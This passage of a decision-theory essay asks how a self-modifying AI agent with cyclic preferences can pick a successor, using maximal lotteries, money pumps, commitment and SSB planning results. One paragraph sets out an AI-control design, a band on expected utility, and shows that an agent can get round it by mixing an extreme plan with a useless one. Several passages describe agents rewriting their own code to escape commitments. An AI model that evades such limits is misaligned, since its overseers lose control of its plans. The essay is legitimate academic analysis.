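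The two views differ most when some members of the cycle are clearly weak. In the earlier example, the fourth successor d loses to both b and c, but it belongs to the cycle at the top because d beats a, a beats b, and b beats d. Jitendranath's proposal therefore permits d. But the maximal lottery over the original three beats d by 1/9, so an agent that picks d passes up something it strictly prefers. This comparison does not arise for Jitendranath, who works only with the direction of preferences. An agent that has preference strengths and can randomize has a good reason to reject property κ.

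### Agents that strictly prefer to randomize

Randomizing is sometimes better than any sure option, but for a reason that doesn't apply to the maximal lottery. Icard's main example is limited memory. Suppose a driver will come to 35 stop signs, each watched by a police officer with probability 0.1. A ticket costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1<sup>K</sup>, because the wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times. A driver who cannot remember earlier signs cannot follow this plan, but does better by driving through each sign with probability 0.1 than by always stopping or never stopping. Randomizing lets this driver stop at some signs and not others, which no fixed habit could do. The maximal lottery doesn't add any option in this way, because it can only result in a, b or c, and the agent could have any of these without it.

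An agent can also care about the lottery itself. One design from discussions of AI control aims to keep expected utility within a band instead of maximizing it. Suppose three actions have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Chance removes one action, and the agent must take one of the other two. If 0 and 10 remain, a fair coin toss gives an expected utility of 5, while either action by itself misses the band. The agent therefore strictly prefers to toss the coin. Icard's analysis allows this kind of exception because the value function is not convex.

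This agent may even choose in a cycle. Suppose it must decide in advance, without tossing a coin, what it will take from each pair. It has eight possible policies. One cyclic policy is to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other reverses all three choices. Both have an expected utility of 5. The other six are transitive, and their expected utilities are 1⅔, 3⅓, 6⅔ or 8⅓, all outside the band. An agent with these goals therefore has a reason not to turn itself into the expected utility maximiser that Omohundro predicts.

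The band was meant to discourage extreme plans, which might have dangerous side effects. It does not do this reliably, because the agent can mix an extreme plan with a useless one and get an acceptable average. But because this agent prefers the lottery to each action in it, it has a stronger reason to randomize than an agent with cyclic preferences over its successors.

Incomplete preferences can provide a reason to commit to randomizing in advance. An agent has incomplete preferences if there are options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Suppose an agent prefers one successor to another only if both of its internal parties do. They agree that an improved fast successor is better than an ordinary fast one, and that an improved safe successor is better than an ordinary safe one. They disagree about whether speed or safety matters more. The agent expects one of two offers:

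- With probability 2/3, it will have the ordinary fast successor and can exchange it for the improved safe one.
- With probability 1/3, it will have the ordinary safe successor and can exchange it for the improved fast one.

If the agent refuses all exchanges, it gets an unimproved successor that is fast with probability 2/3 and safe with probability 1/3. If it accepts all exchanges, it gets an improved successor, but one that is fast with probability 1/3 and safe with probability 2/3, so the party that cares about speed may object. The agent can instead commit to accepting the first offer half the time and the second offer always. The probabilities of fast and safe are then the same as if it had refused, but the successor is improved with probability 2/3, so both parties prefer this to refusing.

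The commitment works only if the agent knows roughly how likely each offer is and can bind itself, because when the first offer arrives it has no preference for accepting. Randomizing is also unnecessary for avoiding obviously bad trades, since the agent can refuse to trade for any option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, can find its maximal lottery without forecasting future offers. But both parties in this example strictly gain from randomizing, which the maximal lottery does not guarantee. Zollman warns that an agent that strictly prefers to randomize may prefer not to learn the result and, once it does, may want to toss the coin again.

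### A stable decision without a lottery

An agent may be able to settle on one successor without randomizing if it takes into account how it would reason after changing its mind. Vartiainen (2006), in *Cognitive Equilibrium*, models reasoning as a game that the agent plays with itself. At each stage the agent considers one option and either adopts it, which ends the game, or replaces it with another. If it never adopts an option, it gets a bad outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does after every possible history, and it is a cognitive equilibrium if the agent can never get a better outcome by departing from it once.

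For the cycle of a, b and c, Vartiainen's general construction needs the agent to remember one successor as a reference point. The agent adopts the successor on the table if it is the reference point or loses to it. Otherwise, the agent replaces it with the third successor:

| Reference point | a on the table | b on the table | c on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | adopt a | adopt b | replace with b |
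| b | replace with c | adopt b | adopt c |
| c | adopt a | replace with a | adopt c |

The reference point changes as the agent reasons. If the agent passes over a successor that the table marks for adoption, that successor becomes the new reference point. If the table specifies a replacement, that replacement becomes the reference point.

Suppose a is both on the table and the reference point. The agent prefers c, so it considers putting c on the table. But a would remain the reference point, and the strategy would then replace c with b and adopt b. Since the agent prefers a to b, it does better to adopt a straight away. Similarly, if b is on the table and a is the reference point, the agent might hope to get a. But passing over b would make b the reference point, and the strategy would then replace a with c, which is worse than b. Since each attempt to improve would leave the agent worse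 off, it adopts the option on the table.

Vartiainen proves that a cognitive equilibrium exists whenever the agent has finitely many options and a strict preference between every two. The agent needs no random device or comparison strengths, so any drawback of randomizing doesn't matter. The method can also exclude weak options. Successor d can never be the outcome, because c beats d, and the only successor that beats c, which is b, also beats d. The maximal lottery excludes d too, but picking freely from the cycle does not.

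However, a cognitive equilibrium does not by itself determine which of a, b and c the agent adopts, because each is the outcome for some starting point. The agent adopts b, for example, if b is the first option considered and also the reference point. Vartiainen suggests that the status quo or the first option the agent encounters might be a natural starting point. An agent choosing among three untried successors may have no such starting point, though a shopper might. The maximal lottery instead selects a successor by chance, with probabilities that depend on the agent's preferences rather than on where its reasoning began.

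The equilibrium also depends on limiting how the agent can change its strategy. Vartiainen's agent can depart from the strategy only finitely many times, after which it follows it again. This limit would make no difference with transitive preferences, but Vartiainen acknowledges that it has to be assumed with cyclic ones. The justification is that choosing a whole new strategy would be like choosing an outcome, and would need a further reasoning process behind it. An agent that can rewrite its own code may well be able to choose a new strategy. When a is on the table, it could delete the rule that replaces c with b and then adopt c, which it prefers to a. But it could rewrite the rules again to get b, and again to get a, so it would cycle among strategies instead of successors.

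## Whether the successor that is drawn will stand

A maximal lottery is stable before the draw, because the agent prefers no alternative to it. The result is stable after the draw only if the agent also prefers no alternative to the successor that the lottery selects. In a cycle this never happens, since each successor loses to another. In the running example, the agent would judge the three possible results as follows:

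| Successor selected | Probability | Successor the agent would rather have | Strength of that preference | Compared with drawing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/6 | c | 2/3 | tie |
| b | 1/3 | a | 1 | tie |
| c | 1/2 | b | 1/3 | tie |

If the lottery selects a, the agent prefers c to a by 2/3. Yet it is indifferent between keeping a and running the lottery again, because the lottery ties with every successor it might select. Likewise, if the lottery selects b or c, the agent prefers another successor but is indifferent between keeping the one selected and drawing again. The agent knows before the draw that it will want to replace the result, with an average preference strength of 11/18.

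An agent that can modify itself only once can't replace the successor it draws, even if it would prefer another. If it can modify itself again, that successor may last only until the next modification.

### Money pumps

The usual warning about agents that keep trading one option for another is the money pump, a series of trades that returns them to where they started with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a candidate whom a dean has offered a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three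 changes the candidate has the original offer again and has lost $60.

Foresight stops this simple version. Suppose an agent has successor a and knows that someone will offer it c for a, then b for c, then a for b, each for a small fee. It would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave it with a minus the fees. It prefers to keep c, so it makes only the first trade. But Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, shows that a persistent exploiter can defeat this defence by repeating any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. The agent will accept the last offer, whatever it then has. Working backwards, it sees that refusing either earlier offer would leave it with the option one step before the one it would get by accepting, and it prefers the later option. So it accepts all three offers and pays three fees to end up with a, the successor it started with.

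In Gustafsson's version, the agent pays at once. The agent starts with a, and the exploiter first offers to go away for a fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers b for a, and if it refuses again, c for a. Accepting any offer ends the dealings. The agent would accept c at the end, so the second offer is a choice between b and c, and it would take b. That makes the first offer a choice between b and a minus the fee. The agent prefers a minus the fee, so it pays to keep what it already had.

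Brandl and Brandt reply that a money pump works by never letting the agent choose from all the options at once. If the agent could choose from all mixtures of the three options, it would take its best mixture and would not be tempted to exchange it later. They also cite Fishburn's remark that the pump applies transitive thinking, in the form of money, to an intransitive world. Their reply suits a self-modifying agent better than it suits the professor, because the agent can build all three successors and mix them itself, while the dean controls which contracts the professor is offered.

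The reply has a gap, because the maximal lottery only ties with a, b and c. The agent would refuse to pay any fee to trade the lottery for one of them. But an exploiter could offer a plus one cent, which the agent would prefer to the lottery, and then charge the agent for moving to c, to b and back to a. To be safe, the agent must look ahead or adopt a rule of keeping an undefeated lottery.

The reply also depends on the agent still having the mixture. Once the lottery has selected a successor, the agent has only that successor, and an exploiter can start the money pump from there.

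### Shares and draws

Brandl and Brandt's main example divides a budget instead of drawing a winner. A body of 100 delegates has to split a tax budget among education, transportation, health and the military, and four parties have each made a proposal, labelled A to D. The delegates prefer A to B by 70 votes to 30, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 55 to 45. The best mixture is 1/6 of A, 1/6 of B and 2/3 of C, with no weight on D. It gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transportation, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military.

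The delegates can adopt these percentages as the budget. The budget would remain a mixture while they spend the money, so a motion to replace it with A, B or C can only tie under their rule for comparing mixtures. If they instead used the percentages as probabilities and drew one proposal, they would probably get C, and 55 of them would then want to replace it with B.

An agent can use its maximal lottery in either way. It can draw once and become a, b or c, or it can keep all three in fixed proportions:

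- It can share its time, running as a for four hours a day, as b for eight and as c for twelve.
- It can run six copies at once, one of a, two of b and three of c.
- It can become a single successor that draws a, b or c afresh for each decision.

These arrangements last only if the agent judges the mixture as a whole. In the case of the six copies, an agent looking at the one copy of a by itself would rather have another copy of c. That swap would leave two copies of b and four of c, a mixture that ties with the old one but loses to b by 2/9. An agent that compares whole mixtures therefore doesn't prefer the swap and has a good reason to avoid it, but one that reviews its copies one by one would make the swap and soon be replacing copies of c with copies of b. Under the other two arrangements, the agent faces the same temptation each hour or at each decision.

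Averaging the comparison strengths is also less obviously right for shares than for draws. It works well when the successors are game-playing programs and the agent pairs its copies at random with a rival's, because the average strength is then the expected share of matches won minus the share lost. It also works for a program that draws its style of play before each match. It doesn't work for a fixed timetable that a rival knows, because the rival can run c during a's hours, a during b's and b during c's, and win by 11/18 on average. The same problem arose when two plans used the same roll of a die, and the agent can avoid it by making its timetable unpredictable.

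The parts of a mixture can also affect one another. If a starts a long calculation in the morning and c has to finish it, the result may be worse than either would have produced alone. Six copies running together may share what they learn or compete for memory. Such a mixture is a new option, and the agent has to compare it with the others directly, because the strengths between a, b and c do not determine how good it is.

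Brandl and Brandt also require the delegates' proposals to be affinely independent, which means that no two sets of weights produce the same budget. With four departments, there can therefore be at most four proposals. Three successors would violate this requirement if they were identical except that they spent 20%, 50% and 80% of their computing time checking their own work. An agent that alternates equally between the first and the third spends 50% of its time on checking, like the second. If it prefers the second to each of the others, the averaging formula implies that it also prefers the second to this mixture, even if there is no real difference between them. This problem doesn't arise with single draws, because a coin toss between 20% and 80% never produces 50%.

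### What it costs to leave the draw open

If the agent does draw a single successor, later trades can undo the benefit. An online exchange about "unlosing agents" has a good example. These are agents that may start out with a cycle but rule out rankings as they make choices, so that they never pay to go round and round. A critic imagined an agent that prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by at least a dollar, and compared three offers:

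1. The agent gets a, b or c at random, with equal chances.
2. It gets one of them at random and then has two opportunities to pay $1 for the successor it prefers to the one it has.
3. It pays $2 and gets one of them at random.

An expected utility maximiser would find the second offer at least as good as the first, since it can decline to trade. An unlosing agent pays to trade both times. For example, if it draws a, it moves to c and then to b. Each successor still has a probability of 1/3 at the end, so for this agent the second offer is equivalent to the third.

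The defender of unlosing agents replied that nobody had trapped the agent in a loop. Given a direct choice, it would take the first offer over the third, and if it looked ahead it could break the cycle at the beginning instead of the end. Another participant answered that it would then simply be an expected utility maximiser, but this does not follow, because the agent needs no ranking of a, b and c to break the cycle early. It could keep its cyclic preferences and decide before the draw not to trade afterwards. The example does show, as the defender accepted, that some ways of resolving a cycle are better than others.

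Gustafsson uses a similar set-up against agents that plan ahead. The agent starts with an equal chance of a, b and c. It can pay a small fee now to rule out any later trade. If it declines, it can pay a larger fee after the draw to replace whatever it gets with something it prefers. The agent knows that it would accept the later trade in every case, and that the chances would still be 1/3 each. It therefore pays the small fee to avoid paying the larger one, although it could have kept the lottery for free by declining both offers.

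When the preferences differ in strength, trading after the draw also moves the probabilities away from those of the maximal lottery. If the agent in the running example draws from its maximal lottery and then makes one trade, it ends up with a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. This lottery loses to a by 7/18. An agent that wanted an undefeated plan would therefore rule out trades before drawing, even if they were free.

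A program that can rewrite itself may be able to make its draw final by deleting the code that would let it trade. Gustafsson objects to theories on which adopting a plan makes people unable to depart from it, because people plainly can change their minds. If someone can remove later opportunities, Gustafsson treats doing so as an additional option at the start, which may have drawbacks serious enough to rule it out. That seems right for programs too. Whether making the draw final is worthwhile for the agent depends on how hard it is to build a successor that cannot reopen it.

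### Whether the draw gives a reason to stop

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to bind itself, because the draw gives it a reason to keep the result. The classic example comes from Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Once the coin has landed, the child who lost could point out that their mother still prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat. By that reasoning, she should toss again after every result.

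Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, note that the dilemma looks even worse if one of the two results is better than the other, since the chooser would then never accept the worse one. An agent with cyclic preferences is in a still harder position, because it prefers something else to whatever it draws. They report Machina's answer that preferences after the draw must take into account the risks the chooser has already borne. On this view, the mother who gives the treat to the winner is completing a fair procedure, and the chance the other child had still counts as part of what she did.

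Applied to successors, this answer has a precise consequence. Suppose the lottery selects a. If the agent still considers the whole lottery, including the results that did not occur, its decision about a changes the probabilities of the plan it is carrying out:

| What the agent does whenever it draws a | a | b | c | How the whole plan compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Ties with a, b and c |
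| Draws once more and keeps the result | 1/36 | 7/18 | 7/12 | Loses to b by 1/6 |
| Switches to c | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Loses to b by 2/9 |

Only the first plan is undefeated, so on Machina's view the rule that required the agent to run the lottery also requires it to keep a.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, make a similar calculation for the coin toss. If the mother tosses a second time whenever one particular child wins the first toss, that child's overall chance falls to 1/4 and the other's rises to 3/4, so the procedure is no longer fair. They also consider a case closer to a cycle, in which a decision maker can either give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others, which slightly reduces the winner's benefit. After the toss, it would be more efficient to ignore the result and give the good to the first person. They argue that the decision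 maker should still respect the result, because having a fair chance is itself a benefit, and ignoring the coin would take that benefit away.

This is a good reason to abide by a coin toss between people, but it is much weaker for a single agent. Even the child who loses the mother's toss benefits from having had a chance. When an agent draws its successor, there may be nobody who benefited from the chance of becoming c. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A rational arbitrator can strictly prefer a public coin toss to giving the item directly to one person if people care about procedures, but cannot strictly prefer a secret toss. The argument would be stronger for an agent made up of internal parties that want different successors and have agreed to a draw. If the party that favours a wins the draw and the agent then draws again, that party can complain as the child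 could.

Without such parties, the agent needs some other reason to take into account results that did not occur. In *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, Trautmann and Wakker (2010) explain that the mother's view conflicts with consequentialism, which evaluates each branch of a decision as if the other branches had never existed. They expect people to care about the process before a draw and mainly about the outcome afterwards.

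Gustafsson thinks that the second attitude is the rational one, because having adopted a plan doesn't in itself give you a reason to follow it, and the plan no longer achieves your ends once you prefer to depart from it. He also considers agents that follow a plan unless they prefer not to. If such an agent had drawn a, it would decline to draw again, since keeping a and drawing again tie, but it would still switch to c.

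Which side is right depends on what the agent's preference for c over a is about. If it is a preference between results, regardless of what else might have happened, Gustafsson is right and the agent will not keep the successor it draws. If the agent cares about which lottery it carries out, Machina's answer works. We cannot use the averaging formula to decide between these views, because it compares lotteries that the agent has not yet run.

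### Who judges the result

Both views assume that the agent keeps its preferences after the draw. A self-modification may change them, and the successor then decides whether to modify itself again. Whether the result lasts therefore depends on what each successor would want.

The draw is final if every successor ranks itself first. Successor a would then not want to become c, even though the agent that created it preferred c to a. Gustafsson objects to escaping a money pump by revising one's preferences, because the original preferences still seem irrational if an agent has to give them up to avoid exploitation. Even if this is right, an agent with cyclic preferences can still use the method to get a successor that lasts. However, the original agent may care whether its successor ranks itself first, in which case it must include this trait in the comparisons before it calculates the lottery.

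If every successor keeps the cycle instead, any successor can reopen the draw. Successor a prefers c to itself, and if it trades whenever it can, it will become c, then b, then a again. If it follows its predecessor's rule of choosing the undefeated lottery, it will draw again, and so will each later successor. This never settles on one successor, but over many draws it will select a about one sixth of the time, b one third and c one half, so the agent in effect divides its time among the three even if it didn't intend to.

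If there is a deadline, repeated drawing does no harm beyond using resources. When every successor draws again regardless of what it is, only the last draw matters, and its probabilities are still 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. These probabilities would change if successors drew again only after certain results, or traded directly.

The lottery's probabilities are most misleading when the possible successors have different preferences. Suppose a ranks itself first, while b and c keep the cycle and run the original lottery again. Each draw has a 1/6 chance of selecting a, which ends the process. The chance that the process is still going after n draws is (5/6)<sup>n</sup>, which is about 33% after six draws and 3% after twenty. It therefore ends at a with probability 1. On average this takes six draws, of which two select b and three select c.

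The original agent calculated a lottery that assigns a probability of only 1/6 to a, but in the long run it is certain to end up with a, which loses to c by 2/3. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because the agent applied the theorem to the wrong outcomes. It assumed that adopting b or c would leave it with b or c, when either choice would eventually lead to a.

An agent may not need a lottery once it counts only the successors that would last. Suppose a and c each rank themselves first, and only b draws again. The original lottery then ends at a with probability 1/4 and at c with probability 3/4, and it loses by 1/6 to choosing c for certain. The agent's preferences were cyclic only because it counted b as a successor it could keep. Without b, only a and c remain, and the agent prefers c, so it should adopt c directly.

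The agent may be able to build versions of b and c that will not draw again. If these versions compare with a and with each other just as b and c did, the maximal lottery still has probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and this time the agent will keep what it draws. If it cannot build such versions, adopting b or c is only the first in a series of choices, and the agent has to compare whole series.

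## Plans that involve several modifications

When an agent reaches its final form through several modifications, it has to choose among plans that specify what to do at every step. It can calculate a maximal lottery over plans just as it does over single successors. But partway through a plan it may prefer to do something else, even if its preferences have not changed.

### Three dice

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues use a set of dice that Martin Gardner described in 1970. Two players each choose a die and roll it, and the higher number wins.

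| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 |

Die A beats B only when A rolls a 4 and B rolls a 3, which has probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. Die B beats C whenever B rolls a 6, and also when B rolls a 3 and C rolls a 2, for a total of 6/36 + 15/36 = 21/36. Die C beats A whenever C rolls a 5, and also when C rolls a 2 and A rolls a 1, for a total of 18/36 + 3/36 = 21/36. No two dice share a number, so there are no ties. Subtracting the probability of losing gives the strengths:

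- φ(A,B) = 25/36 − 11/36 = 14/36
- φ(B,C) = 21/36 − 15/36 = 6/36
- φ(C,A) = 21/36 − 15/36 = 6/36

The formula for a cycle of three gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 6 to 6 to 14, so the maximal lottery is 3/13 for A, 3/13 for B and 7/13 for C. It ties with A, for example, because its expected loss from selecting B, 3/13 × 14/36, equals its expected gain from selecting C, 7/13 × 6/36.

### The same choice in two steps

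Gilbert and colleagues then split the decision into two steps. The player first accepts or declines A, and after declining it chooses between B and C. For a self-modifying agent, declining A could mean adopting an intermediate version that can later become B or C but not A. To follow the maximal lottery, the agent must decline A with probability 10/13 and then choose C with probability 7/10, which gives C an overall probability of 10/13 × 7/10 = 7/13.

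The player in the example follows this plan. An agent that reconsiders at the second step would abandon it, because only B and C are left and it prefers B by 6/36. Calculating a new maximal lottery doesn't help, since with these two options the lottery gives B for certain. An agent that recalculates at every step therefore abandons the lottery it calculated at the start.

This agent ends up with A with probability 3/13 and B with probability 10/13. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery ties with everything, so the new mixture ties with the original plan, and comparing the two does not reveal a mistake. But the new mixture loses to A by 10/13 × 14/36 = 35/117, or about 0.30.

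Suppose instead that the agent foresees its later choice. It knows that declining A means getting B, and it prefers A to B and to any mixture of the two. It therefore takes A at once, and A loses to C by 1/6.

| Agent | A | B | C | Worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan | 3/13 | 3/13 | 7/13 | None |
| Reconsiders at the second step | 3/13 | 10/13 | 0 | 0.30, to A |
| Foresees its later choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17, to C |

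Decision theorists call an agent "sophisticated" if it predicts its later choices and works back from them, and "resolute" if it chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it. Only the resolute agent carries out the maximal lottery.

The sophisticated agent's choice also depends on the order of the steps. If it must first take or decline B, it takes B, because it knows it would later choose C over A and it prefers B to C. If it must first take or decline C, it takes C for the same reason. It always takes the die it can have without facing a second choice. The order matters in the same way when an agent compares successors in pairs and discards the losers. The order can even lead the sophisticated agent to choose B, which has the worst defeat of the three dice.

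*Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria* (Gilbert, 2017) shows that foresight can also make an agent turn down free benefits. In the example, an agent has A, and it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone offers it B and a small payment in exchange for A. If it accepts, it can exchange B for C and another payment, and then C for A and a third payment. The agent foresees that it would refuse the last exchange because it prefers C to A. The second exchange would therefore leave it with C, so it would refuse that too because it prefers B. The first exchange would then leave it with B, so it refuses and keeps A, although accepting all three would have given it A and three payments. In the same way, an agent might decline a series of small upgrades that would have turned it into a better version of itself.

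The ordinary money pump is a weaker objection to sophisticated agents. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, say that such an agent would pay to trade around the whole cycle, but foresight would make it stop after the first trade, as with the simple money pump described earlier.

### Why an optimal plan can have parts that are not optimal

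Backward induction is the standard way to solve a problem with several steps. The agent solves the last decision first, treats that solution as fixed, and works back to the start. The method relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, that every part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. The principle holds for an agent that maximizes expected utility but can fail for one with SSB preferences.

To see why, suppose that a plan reaches the second step with probability λ and chooses s there. If the agent replaces s with s′, the plan's strength against any rival q changes by

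λ[φ(s′,q) − φ(s,q)].

Under expected utility, the expression in brackets is u(s′) − u(s), whatever q is. A better part therefore improves the whole plan against every rival. With SSB preferences, the change can depend on the rival. Replacing C with B has these effects, before multiplying by λ:

| Rival | Strength of B | Strength of C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −14/36 | 6/36 | −20/36 |
| B | 0 | −6/36 | 6/36 |
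| C | 6/36 | 0 | 6/36 |

B does better than C against B and C but much worse against A. The original plan gives C a high probability because C beats A, but A is no longer an option at the second step. A direct comparison between B and C therefore leaves out the main reason for choosing C.

The principle can also fail without a cycle. Gilbert and Spanjaard turn the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's experiment into a two-stage decision. The chooser has a 75% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chooses between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Someone with the majority's preferences would plan to gamble, but on reaching the choice would prefer the certain $3,000. This happens because these preferences violate independence, so removing the cycle from an agent's preferences would not always make it keep to its plans.

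### Finding a plan when there are many steps

*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) applies the theory to Markov decision processes. At each step of such a process, the agent chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. If the numbers of steps, states and actions are finite, so is the number of plans that don't randomize. The minimax theorem therefore applies to these plans as it does to single successors, and some mixture of them is undefeated.

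The theorem covers an agent that will modify itself at most a fixed number of times, such as ten. An agent that could keep modifying itself forever might have infinitely many plans, and the theorem does not guarantee an undefeated mixture in that case.

A plan may also need to take account of what the agent has accumulated along the way. In one of Gilbert's examples, an agent reaches the same state with either 2 or 5 points, each with probability 1/2. It wants to finish with at least 11 points, and it has two options:

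- Option 1 adds 7 points with probability 0.6 and otherwise 4.
- Option 2 adds 9 points with probability 0.5 and otherwise none.

Always choosing option 1 succeeds with probability 0.3, and always choosing option 2 succeeds with probability 0.5. Choosing option 2 with 2 points and option 1 with 5 points succeeds with probability 0.55. If the agent passes through several versions of itself, each version must therefore inherit any record the plan depends on.

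Finding the undefeated mixture is a separate problem because the number of plans doubles with each separate yes-or-no decision. An agent with twenty such decisions has over a million plans. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) used linear programming to find optimal choices, but only after listing the plans in a table.

Gilbert and Spanjaard avoid listing every plan by representing the problem as a decision tree, which branches at every choice and every chance event. They describe a randomized plan by its probability of reaching each point in the tree. To test a plan p, they give each final outcome x the score φ(x,p), so a rival plan's average score is its strength against p. Because p is fixed, finding the strongest rival is an ordinary expected utility problem, which backward induction can solve. A linear program then finds the plan whose strongest rival is as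 weak as possible, so no rival beats it.

This method takes polynomial time, so the number of calculations grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree, but it is still slow on large trees. In Gilbert's tests on random trees, the linear program took an average of 54 seconds for trees of height 12. A faster method starts by finding the best plan in a small part of the tree. It then adds the strongest rival from the full tree and repeats the search until no rival beats the current plan. This took 2 seconds for trees of height 16. An agent that cannot list all its possible plans could search in a similar way, if it can find good rivals to its current plan.

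### Planning without randomizing

The problem becomes much harder if the agent refuses to randomize. There may be no undefeated plan, so Gilbert and Spanjaard look for the non-randomizing plan whose worst defeat by another such plan is smallest. For the dice, A and C are equally good by this standard, since each loses to another die by 6/36. B is worse because it loses to A by 14/36.

Gilbert and Spanjaard prove that finding such a plan in a decision tree is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows such a method. Their proof uses one of these problems, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause gives three settings, such as "x is true, y is false or z is true", and holds if at least one of them is met.

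They turn a 3-SAT problem with n variables and m clauses into a decision tree as follows:

1. At the start, the agent can enter the main part of the tree or take a "challenge" to one of the clauses.
2. In the main part, chance picks one of the variables, and the agent makes it true or false.
3. Chance then picks one of the clauses that this setting satisfies, each with probability 1/m, or else a blank outcome.

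The agent prefers each clause to that clause's challenge by nm, but prefers the challenge to every other clause and to the blank outcome by 1. All plans that enter the main part tie with each other. If such a plan can produce a given clause, it does so with probability at least 1/(nm). This adds at least 1 to the plan's strength against the clause's challenge, while the other outcomes subtract less than 1, so the plan beats the challenge. If the plan can never produce the clause, it loses to the challenge. So a plan that enters the main part is undefeated exactly when its settings satisfy every clause.

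The decisions in this tree are hard to make separately, even though chance selects only one variable for the agent to set. Whether satisfying a clause in one branch matters depends on whether the agent would have satisfied it in another. Backward induction does not account for this dependence because it solves each branch separately.

The result holds even without a cycle among the final outcomes. Gilbert and Spanjaard give a second version in which the outcomes are numbers. The agent prefers higher numbers, but it compares two lotteries by which is more likely to give the higher number.

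Planning is easier if the agent's preferences over lotteries are also transitive. In weighted expected utility, a special case of SSB utility, φ(x,y) = u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x), where w is always positive. Each lottery then has a score, its average u divided by its average w, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher score. This theory allows the switch in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, so the principle of optimality can still fail. But some plan that doesn't randomize is always optimal. Gilbert and Spanjaard show how to find one in polynomial time, so the failure of the principle does not by itself make planning hard.

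If an agent with cyclic preferences can randomize, an undefeated plan always exists and is easier to find. But these results are about calculating a plan at the start, on the assumption that the agent will carry it out.

### Drawing a whole plan at the start

The agent could make all its random choices before the first step. In the dice example, Gilbert and colleagues have the player draw one of three plans:

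- Take A, with probability 3/13.
- Decline A and then take B, with probability 3/13.
- Decline A and then take C, with probability 7/13.

The player follows the selected plan to the end. Gilbert and colleagues point out that randomizing at each step gives the same final probabilities. Gilbert reports a proof by Collins and McNamara that every lottery over whole plans has an equivalent that randomizes step by step, and vice versa.

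An agent that draws its plan first still has a reason to depart from it. If it draws the plan that leads to C, it will prefer B as soon as it has made the draw, and at the second step it will still prefer B by 1/6. Drawing early therefore requires that the agent can commit itself to the plan and stay committed for longer than if it drew later.

Randomizing later can make commitment slightly easier. Just before the second random choice, the agent prefers B for certain to the planned mixture of B and C by only 7/10 × 1/6 = 7/60. Suppose the agent departs from the plan only when it prefers the alternative by more than 0.15, perhaps because the intermediate version would have to rewrite protected code. It would then make the random choice, but would abandon a plan it already knew would lead to C. This advantage disappears if the agent can stop between seeing the result and carrying out the modification.

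An early draw has a different advantage for an agent that builds its own successors, because the agent then knows the rest of its plan when it designs the intermediate version. If it has drawn C, it can build a version that can become C but not B, or one that prefers C. But it must do this while it still prefers B, so it already needs some commitment to C before it can build more into the intermediate version.

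An agent that can bind itself only partly might look for a compromise. Gilbert describes an approach that treats the agent at each decision point as a separate self and looks for a plan that none of these selves finds too bad, but leaves its use with SSB preferences to future work. For the dice, one version would minimize the larger of two numbers, the plan's worst defeat at the start and the strength of the agent's preference for B at the second step. The best compromise is to take A with probability 0.62 and otherwise choose C with probability 0.39, which makes both numbers about 0.065. The agent's reason to depart at the second step falls by almost half, from 0.117, but the plan now loses to both A and C.

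The scores that Gilbert and Spanjaard use to test a plan suggest another way to keep to the maximal lottery. Suppose at the second step the agent compares B and C with the whole original plan instead of with each other. Both tie with it, so the agent has no reason to replace the planned mixture with B. This resembles Machina's view that an agent should still consider results that did not occur. This argument has the same weakness as other arguments from ties, because the agent also has no positive reason to choose C with probability 7/10.

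To use this standard, the intermediate version would have to inherit the original plan and a rule for following it when the options tie. If it inherited only the agent's preferences among A, B and C, it would choose B.

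## Processes and learning algorithms that approach a maximal lottery

The agent can calculate its maximal lottery from known comparison strengths, or approach it by making many comparisons and following a simple rule after each one. With some of these step-by-step methods, only the average over time approaches the lottery, while the option the agent would adopt keeps changing.

### A population of copies

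*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a voting process that approaches a maximal lottery. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, and the option the voter prefers is the decision for that round. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both balls back. Occasionally, a mutation also gives a random ball a random new label.

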